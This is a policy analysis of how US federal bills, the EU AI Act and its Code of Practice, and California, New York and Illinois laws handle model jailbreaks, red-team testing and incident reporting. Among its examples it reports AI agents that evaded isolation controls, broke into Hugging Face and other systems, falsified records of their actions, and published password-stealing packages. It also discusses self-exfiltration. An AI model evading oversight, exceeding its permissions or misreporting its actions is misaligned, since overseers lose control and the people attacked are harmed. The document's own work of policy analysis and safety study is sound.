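Developers know their own models best, but they also want to sell them. Private evaluators are more independent, but they may hesitate to upset a developer whose contract they hope to renew. Anthropic's draft would forbid tying an evaluator's pay to its findings, and so would the FRONTIER Act's rules for annual audits. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would also lose its license if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. Government testers don't depend on developers for business and can use classified knowledge of real attacks, but after the Fable 5 order, some developers may worry about what else officials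 would do with the results.

Testers also need enough time. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defense in January 2026. A team of ten would need about 21 working days to do the same amount of work, which would just fit into the 30 days in Trump's order. In the 14 days that some in industry wanted, that team would have about 800 hours, roughly half what the exercise took. In 90 days it would have about 5,000 hours, though no number of hours guarantees that testers will find a jailbreak.

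Testers can test a chatbot's safeguards with the same kind of access that customers have. To learn what an attacker would gain by defeating those safeguards, they also need a version with the safeguards switched off. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill goes much further and would let the energy secretary request a model's weights, code and training data. These would help testers, but they are also the developer's most valuable secrets, and anyone who stole the weights could misuse the model without a jailbreak.

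The choice of harms matters just as much. The June order covers only hacking, so it would not have covered the bombing plans in GAO's tests. The FRONTIER Act covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, as well as models that act without human oversight or escape control. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition is much broader and includes any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that would include almost every successful jailbreak, even one that only made a chatbot swear.

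The FRONTIER Act also deals sensibly with the moving baseline in the industry's severity scales. It excludes information already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one.

Defining a passing result is the hardest part of writing a testing law. Under the FRONTIER Act, protection would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. That is a reasonable principle, but two honest verifiers could apply it to the same red-team report and disagree. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no pass mark. It would have the Energy Department collect test data and recommend standards to Congress within 360 days, which makes sense if nobody yet knows what a good standard would be.

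As a result, the bill would block a release if the developer stayed out of the program, but a developer that took part could release a model the day after receiving an alarming report. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test and leaves it unclear whether the developer must wait for the result. Anthropic's draft has a clear stopping rule but a very high threshold, with the same figures for deaths and damage as the FRONTIER Act. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. That would prevent a repeat of the June order.

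### What Fable 5's tests could establish

Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch. Expert testers had found no universal jailbreak by June 30, but Amazon's researchers had needed only days to find their bypass.

These results are compatible because a red team that finds a jailbreak proves that one exists, while a team that finds none shows only that its own methods failed in the time available. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 0.3% of the time. But at a success rate of 0.3%, someone who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Attackers also invent techniques that the testers never tried, which this calculation doesn't cover.

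Testing could therefore support the claim that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was hard to find, but not the claim that the model had no jailbreaks. Amazon's discovery does not contradict the first claim. Fable 5 would probably have passed a compulsory test before release, given CAISI's high opinion of its safeguards, but Jassy could still have called the White House two days later.

The test might have improved what happened next, because officials would have had a record of what the testers had tried, what they had obtained and which weaknesses Anthropic had accepted. They could have compared Amazon's report with that record in an afternoon. If government testers and Anthropic had also agreed before the launch on which requests counted as routine defensive work, there would have been less to argue about on June 12.

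### Whether red-teaming measures the model or the testers

Michael Feffer and co-authors raised a more basic doubt in a 2024 paper, asking whether red-teaming was "security theater", a display of caution that does little to protect anyone. They surveyed how AI systems were red-teamed and concluded that the practice lacked structure and standardization. They saw some value in it but objected that companies and policymakers treated it as an answer to every risk. They also listed questions that organizers should settle and document in advance.

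One of those choices is what instructions organizers give to testers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) later tested how much the instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found that the instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail and others left the definition to the tester.

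The researchers then took real instructions from five organizations, including Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI. They rewrote each set to cover three areas of harm (physical, psychological and loss of human autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. An AI red-teamer followed each version to write 100 attacks, and the researchers ran these against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Only the instructions and the target varied, and another AI system judged whether each attack had succeeded.

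| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples of harmful behavior | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Explicit definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the target harm | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

The averages hide large differences between models. On GLM-5.2, the largest model in the study, 13.9% of attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded when the instructions named only that broad area, but 5.3% succeeded when they named a specific danger. The researchers suggest that the specific request triggered refusals. A regulator who saw only the 5.3% figure would think the model much safer than a regulator who saw only the 13.9% figure.

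Feffer and colleagues estimate that the area of harm assigned to testers affects the odds of a successful attack nearly as much as the model being tested. Changing the area typically shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. Both effects are modest, and the testers' instructions and the choice of model together explain only about a tenth of the variation in results.

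The study is also a limited guide to policy. No humans took part, and human experts may depend less on the wording of their instructions. The researchers controlled the area of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so something else about those sets may have caused the differences. The main patterns recurred when the researchers used an unnamed commercial frontier model, first as attacker and then as target.

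A defender of red-teaming can accept all of this, because a jailbreak is a real weakness whatever instructions led a tester to it, and the developer can start repairing it. Anthropic justifies red-teaming as a way for the company and its partners to find major jailbreaks before criminals do. The study casts doubt mainly on reassuring results and on comparisons between exercises. Feffer and colleagues do not propose giving up red-teaming, but they want organizers to disclose the instructions or, where the wording could help attackers, at least describe them.

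Standardized tests also address part of the criticism. FAR.AI tested all the models in its July ranking the same way, so differences in instructions can't explain the gap between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. But developers can train their models to withstand a fixed set of attacks without making them much better at resisting new ones. Open-ended red-teaming is harder to prepare for, though its results are harder to compare across models.

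### Whether to make it compulsory

Voluntary testing works worst for the companies that most need it, because developers with weak safeguards have little reason to invite government testers and can decline under the June order. The European Union already legally requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, so a US requirement would not be an entirely new burden for companies that sell there.

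Opponents worry that compulsory reviews would delay models that defenders want, and Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. They also fear that reviews would give officials a regular opportunity to hold up a company they dislike, which is a reasonable fear after the events of June. But Commerce stopped Fable 5 without any testing law, and a statute with the procedural limits that the June order lacked would leave officials less room to act arbitrarily than they have now.

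A false sense of security is harder to guard against. A company whose model has passed an official test will advertise the result, and customers may think nobody can jailbreak the model. Congress could reduce this risk by treating two kinds of test differently. A test using a fixed set of publicly known attacks could have a pass mark, and a developer could not release a model that failed until it had improved the safeguards. Expert red-teaming could have no pass mark, but the regulator would receive a record of the hours spent, the jailbreaks found and the repairs made. The record would need to include the testers' instructions, because a developer could otherwise improve its results by changing those instructions.

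## The EU AI Act: testing, incident reports and fines

The European Union made adversarial testing compulsory while Congress was still debating it. The EU's AI Act, a broad 2024 law, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

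If a jailbreak has not yet hurt anyone, the EU AI Act probably requires the developer to reconsider whether its safeguards are good enough, but probably doesn't require it to report the jailbreak to the AI Office.

### Four duties for the largest models

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Independent experts drafted guidance on these rules for the Commission, and one of them, Zacherl, reproduces it in *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition. The experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced.

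Article 55 of the Act gives the developers of these models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model, which includes adversarial testing.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise while they are still developing the model.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- They must protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack and theft.

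The last duty has little to do with jailbreaks, since a user who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot never obtains the model itself.

Like the US bills, Article 55 sets no pass mark for testing. It doesn't specify how many hours of red-teaming are enough or how bad a result must be before a developer has to hold back a release.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Much of that detail is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A copy of the Commission's list of signatories on ciplawyer.cn (2025) shows that xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with jailbreaks.

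A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all four duties under Article 55, but must find its own way to prove that it meets them. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also plans to concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the Code, according to LawAI's essay *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

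Each signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards it will need at each level. Signatories must always consider four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation of people. A plan for an ordinary bomb, like those GAO's investigators obtained, doesn't clearly fit any of the four, but signatories must also look for other large-scale threats to public safety.

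Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full assessment and sends the AI Office a report on it. The company itself then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin in case people get around its safeguards.

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and lists jailbreaking as an example. The drafters left companies to work out what "sufficiently" means. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests a standard for chemical and biological weapons. A company would release a model with dangerous abilities in those fields only if thousands of hours of red-teaming had not turned up a universal jailbreak. METR cautions that the Code does not prescribe this standard and that meeting it might not be enough. The standard would still be demanding,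 since UK AISI's expert needed only hours to jailbreak the better protected model in its biology comparison.

After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. Evaluators must also get the model's written reasoning, where it exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards, which would let them check the developer's severity score. A signatory does not have to give this access if it has shown that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

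Evaluators also get a limited safe harbor, a promise that the company will not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, they must not misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The company keeps monitoring the model for as long as it is on the market. The Code suggests bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), anonymous reporting channels, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. The company has to keep its report to the AI Office up to date as it learns more.

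CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers these requirements far stricter than existing industry practice. But most of them depend on the company's own judgment of what is adequate or acceptable.

### A published jailbreak, step by step

Suppose a researcher in Lisbon posts a universal jailbreak of a chatbot sold across the EU. The technique gets the model to help with almost any kind of hacking, but nobody has used it in an attack. The developer has signed the Code, and its model is large enough to fall under Article 55.

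The developer first has to work out whether this is a serious incident. The Act defines one by its consequences, which must be at least one of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The researcher's post has caused none of these, so the developer most likely has nothing to report. The Commission also counts some serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but its examples are cyberattacks and the copying of a model's parameters, and getting past a chatbot's refusals is neither.

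The developer must consider whether its risk assessment still holds. Under the Code, it must review its framework if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the framework. The Code lists safeguards becoming "materially less effective" as one example. That description would often fit a universal jailbreak for hacking but usually not a narrow one.

A developer that, like Anthropic, expects universal jailbreaks and relies partly on monitoring could still argue that it had planned for events like the post in its framework. It would need evidence that its monitoring was catching people.

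The developer has to fix the jailbreak only if it decides in that review that the risk is no longer acceptable. It must then improve the safeguards and assess the model again, and restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime if necessary. The Code sets no deadline for the repair. In one respect this is stricter than a deadline, because a company that has judged the risk unacceptable can't keep selling the model as before while engineers work on it. But a company can avoid the whole obligation by judging the risk acceptable.

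If the developer changes its framework, it has to show the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. That could be weeks after the jailbreak appeared, so officials might well learn about the jailbreak first from the researcher's post.

The Code protects independent evaluators to whom the company has given access, so a researcher who found the jailbreak with an ordinary subscription may not qualify. Even a researcher who qualifies would lose the protection by posting the jailbreak without first following the company's disclosure procedure.

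The deadlines are much shorter once the jailbreak contributes to real harm. If a criminal uses it to shut down part of a power grid, a signatory has two days to report after learning of its model's involvement, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The limit is 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property. In the power grid case, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the two-day period. The company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the summary of the Code in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These deadlines come from the Code, so a developer that hasn't signed it has only the Act's vaguer duty to report without undue delay.

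Anthropic would probably not have had to report Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 under these rules, because the jailbreak caused no known harm. The Act's definition of systemic risk also concerns dangers specific to the most advanced models, and Anthropic says weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 did. European officials could still have used a legal procedure to ask Anthropic for its evidence.

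### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office normally begins with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information needed to show it is following the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

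If the developer's answers are not good enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office itself evaluate the model. In the Lisbon case, the Office's testers could try the published technique and measure how much it unlocked, so they wouldn't have to rely on the developer's severity score.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request can also be fined. This power is the nearest European equivalent to the order that took Fable 5 offline, but it deals directly with the danger rather than with exports.

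The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Officials can use these powers without waiting for a serious incident, because the duties to test models and reduce risks always apply. They could question the developer in the Lisbon case on the day the jailbreak appeared. But they would first have to know about it, which is why the definition of a serious incident matters.

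### The gap in the definition

LawAI argues that this definition fits the failures of AI models badly because legislators wrote it for AI systems. The Act distinguishes a model, which is essentially a set of trained parameters, from an AI system, which is a product built on a model for some use. Early drafts covered only systems with a particular purpose. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but never wrote a separate definition of a serious incident for them. The existing definition begins with an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it. The firm adds that companies have criticized many of the definition's terms as vague.

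The essay's main example is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, and about 700 joined the attack. Some falsified the records of what they had done. Nobody had jailbroken the models, but a jailbroken model that attacked another company would raise the same problem of definition.

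The breach doesn't clearly fit any of the four harms. Nobody was hurt. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a serious enough violation of fundamental rights. That leaves serious harm to property, which lawyers seem to understand as damage to physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI may have had no duty to report the breach.

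The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that extend the term to "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". This wording leaves some doubt about whether the model must be the victim of the attack or can be the attacker. LawAI points out that the guidelines mention "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of a secure environment, so a model can evidently cause the breach. This is a fair point, but a model copying itself out is different from a model breaking into somebody else's servers. The Code better supports the reading that a model can be the attacker, because it requires a report when a model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach.

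Neither document binds the courts. LawAI thinks judges should accept the broader reading, since the EU's highest court interprets laws in light of their purpose, and the purpose here is to let regulators know when a serious risk has become real. A company facing a fine could reply, with some justification, that legislators listed four kinds of harm and the Commission can't add a fifth by itself. A regulator can more easily use guidelines to encourage reports than to punish a company for not reporting.

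The guidelines also help only with cybersecurity. If a jailbroken chatbot gave someone workable instructions for growing a dangerous virus, no breach would have occurred, and the developer would have nothing to report until the virus harmed someone. LawAI wants the AI Office to require reports when any of the Code's four main risks materializes or materially increases. Under its proposal, near misses would count only if they show that a model has become considerably more dangerous. Without some such condition, the AI Office would receive a report about almost every model on the market.

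A second legal problem is whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not released. According to LawAI, the Hugging Face attack was carried out mainly by an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but it went on sale on July 9, after the incident had begun. LawAI proposes treating Sol as the model that brings the incident under the Act. OpenAI would then have to include the internal model in its report, since a report that omitted the main model involved would be of little use. This argument would fail in a future incident that involved only internal models.

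Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in these cases. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the AI Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This is a practical line, but it means that a developer finds out whether the law applies only after its containment has failed. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal work, despite the Act's exemptions for research. That would be a firmer basis, and it would not depend on the definition of a serious incident.

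OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. But LawAI writes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. The company has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Uncertainty about the law and a reluctance to invite scrutiny may each explain some of this.

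LawAI also proposes rewarding companies that report incidents. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't protect the company from a fine. Aviation regulators go further by shielding people from some penalties if they report safety problems. The AI Office could offer a milder version by treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. This might produce more reports, but a company shouldn't be able to escape a fine for reckless testing just by reporting it promptly.

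### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks of gaining its powers. Mondaq dates them to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. One set concerned safety and security, including outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

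In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, met the panel of scientific experts that advises the AI Office and raised incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The incidents included three in which Anthropic's Claude got into outside organizations' systems during security tests, after a testing partner had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. A few days after the meeting, Virkkunen said publicly that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, adds that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

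On November 6 the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents had occurred and which of them had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A clearer definition would not solve that problem, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

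Both companies had replied by November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined anyone under these rules, and none of the incidents known to be under investigation was a jailbreak.

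The Commission has moved far more slowly than Washington did over Fable 5. It was still reading letters more than four months after the Hugging Face breach, although its powers had not yet taken effect at the time of the breach. Sending written questions gives companies a fair chance to answer, but it would be far too slow for a jailbreak that criminals were already using. The Commission may also hesitate because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

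Staffing could be just as much of a constraint. When Zacherl and the other drafters published the Code in 2025, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to pay enough to attract technical experts. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. An office without such staff would struggle to judge a developer's claim that a new jailbreak was not a concern.

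## California, New York and Illinois: published plans, incident reports and audits

While Congress debates, three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, although some duties under the Illinois law begin a year later. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents.

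A developer that learns of a jailbreak almost certainly doesn't have to report it under these laws until somebody uses it to cause a disaster. The developer may still have to fix the jailbreak if it promised to do so in its plan, depending on how it worded that promise.

### From reasonable care to disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024. It would have required developers to test their largest models for the ability to cause mass casualties or very costly cyberattacks, take reasonable care to prevent such harm, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the duty of reasonable care, a developer that ignored a dangerous jailbreak could have broken the law even if it had never promised to fix jailbreaks. Developers would also have had to report a critical failure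 of a model's technical controls if it demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well have qualified.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

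Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. SB 53 also selects models by size, so Newsom's first objection applies to it, but covering the wrong models matters less when the law mainly requires documents.

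New York's law also became milder. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, drops the prohibition and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

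### What the three laws require

The final texts are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law. Long passages are identical. All three laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

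| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with plans and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety plan, and a report with each new model | Same, but the plan must be "in detail" | Same as California, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted copy |
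| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Who checks compliance | State officials | State officials | State officials and an annual outside auditor |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

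The safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework" in the laws, must cover ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it then adds and how it uses outsiders to test them. The report that comes with each new model summarizes the results. Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

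If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states give the developer only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so. The maximum penalties are low for large developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The EU, by comparison, can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A developer may worry more about bad publicity than about the penalty.

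### A jailbreak that has hurt nobody

All three states require reports of a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

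The first three events require harm, much as the EU's definition does. The second is the most relevant to jailbreaks, but "catastrophic risk" means only a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

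Suppose a researcher tells a developer about a universal jailbreak that gets its chatbot to give expert-level help with biological weapons. Although few jailbreaks could be more serious, the developer would not have to report it, because the risk has not materialized. Even if someone used the jailbreak to kill one person with poison, it is doubtful that the developer would have to report it, because the law defines catastrophic risk by harm on a far larger scale.

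The definition covers hacking even less well. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so the definition excludes attacks that a human hacker plans with a jailbroken model's help, however much damage the hacker does. The federal government took Fable 5 offline over Amazon's jailbreak, but Anthropic had no duty to report the jailbreak to California, its home state, because Amazon's researchers had harmed nobody and were directing the model themselves.

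The attack plans that GAO's investigators obtained would not count either, because an ordinary bomb is not one of the listed weapons and the chatbots were helping people plan an attack on the grid rather than carrying one out on their own.

Only the fourth event can occur before anyone suffers injury or loss, but it involves a model deceiving its developer. In a jailbreak, the user usually gets around the controls. A lawyer might argue that the definition covers a jailbroken agent that also hid its activity from the developer's monitoring, but the developer could reply that the agent was only doing what the user wanted.

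The fourth event better fits agents that overstep without a jailbreak. During the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of what they had done. California's law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skill. The company may therefore have had to report the breach to California if the false records helped the agents get around its monitoring and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

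The 24-hour rule only shortens the deadline for reporting an event that is already a critical safety incident, so a developer that expects criminals to use a new jailbreak within days still has no duty under these laws to warn anyone. Members of the public can also report incidents to the states, but the same definition of an incident applies, and officials do not have to review their reports.

New York could change this most easily. Its new office can write rules to implement the law and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, so it could try to require reports of severe jailbreaks without new legislation. A developer might argue in court that legislators deliberately limited reports to critical safety incidents. But the legislators also gave the office this power in broad terms, and the examples they listed are explicitly not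 exhaustive.

Legislators could have required developers to report universal jailbreaks that provide expert-level help with the weapons already named in these laws. There is good reason not to extend that duty to every jailbreak, since testers find them in nearly every model and most do little damage. The narrower duty would probably produce few reports, and officials would receive them while there was still time to act.

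### Leaving a known jailbreak open

California, New York and Illinois each require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their safety plans. A developer that doesn't follow its plan can face a penalty, even if it has nothing to report. A voluntary promise about jailbreaks therefore becomes enforceable once a developer puts it in the plan.

Suppose two developers learn on March 1 of the same universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The first has promised in its plan to investigate such jailbreaks within two days and restore protection within 30, while the second has promised to maintain safeguards appropriate to the risk. Neither acts until June. The attorney general would have a simple case against the first company because it missed its own deadlines. In a case against the second, the attorney general would have to prove that its safeguards were no longer appropriate,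 and the company could point to its account monitoring and the small number of people who knew the technique.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. The first developer had the better plan but is more likely to pay a penalty, so its lawyers will probably advise it to remove the deadline from the next version.

New York's wording may limit this problem. Developers in California and Illinois must describe how they "approach" each topic, while in New York they must describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A New York official could object that a general promise of appropriate safeguards is not detailed enough. But a detailed plan can still be weak, and no state sets a minimum level of protection.

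A plan could also cover all ten topics without mentioning how the developer handles jailbreaks after release. The developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to release a model, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. A harmless jailbreak found six months later usually fits neither topic. The developer must also explain what would cause it to update the plan, but it chooses the criteria and has to review the plan only once a year.

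A developer that no longer wants to keep a promise can change its plan, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public can then at least see that the company has weakened a commitment. Changing the plan later probably would not excuse a deadline the company had already missed.

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A company that knew of an unfixed jailbreak for biological weapons could not safely advertise that nobody had ever defeated its protections in that area. If it left the jailbreak out of the report on its next model, that report might be misleading too. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, and a company that admits some jailbreaks will succeed, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, is much less likely to mislead anyone. Candor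 is the safest way to comply, but this rule does not require a developer to fix the jailbreaks it discloses.

Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties. Researchers whose reports the developer ignored cannot sue under these laws, and neither can victims, though victims may have claims under other law. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, concerns developers' liability. The attorney general must first learn that the developer broke its promise. California and Illinois protect safety employees who report violations, but New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section, so officials there would have to rely more on the press, outside researchers and the developer's own documents.

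### Audits as a check on the plan

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its plan and published what the law requires. Neither California nor New York has a similar requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including documents published only in redacted form. The auditor must then describe any material departure from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls and recommend improvements.

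An auditor could find the March 1 report in the first developer's records and see that nobody had fixed the jailbreak by the promised date. An outsider would have difficulty discovering this, since researchers often report jailbreaks confidentially. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

But the auditor verifies compliance and does not have to test the model or try any jailbreaks. A developer with a vague plan and poor safeguards could therefore receive a good report. An annual audit also comes too late for urgent problems. If the audit starts in January, a jailbreak reported the previous March may have gone unfixed for ten months.

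The developer also chooses what to redact. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving the audit. It can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety if it explains in general terms what it removed and why. A responsible company would remove the details of an unfixed jailbreak. But the attorney general, who enforces the law, is also entitled only to a redacted copy, and so might never see the most important finding. Illinois could fix this by giving the attorney general the full report in confidence. The state already exempts such reports from public records requests.

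Illinois also tries to keep auditors independent of the developers that pay them. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But an auditor may still have a reason to be lenient if it wants the developer to hire it again.

The cost of investigations can also make evaluators dependent on AI companies. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face breach using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to an article on the *California is deciding who may verify AI* page of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used was from the same family as those involved in the attack. Few nonprofits could have afforded the same investigation without OpenAI's help, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

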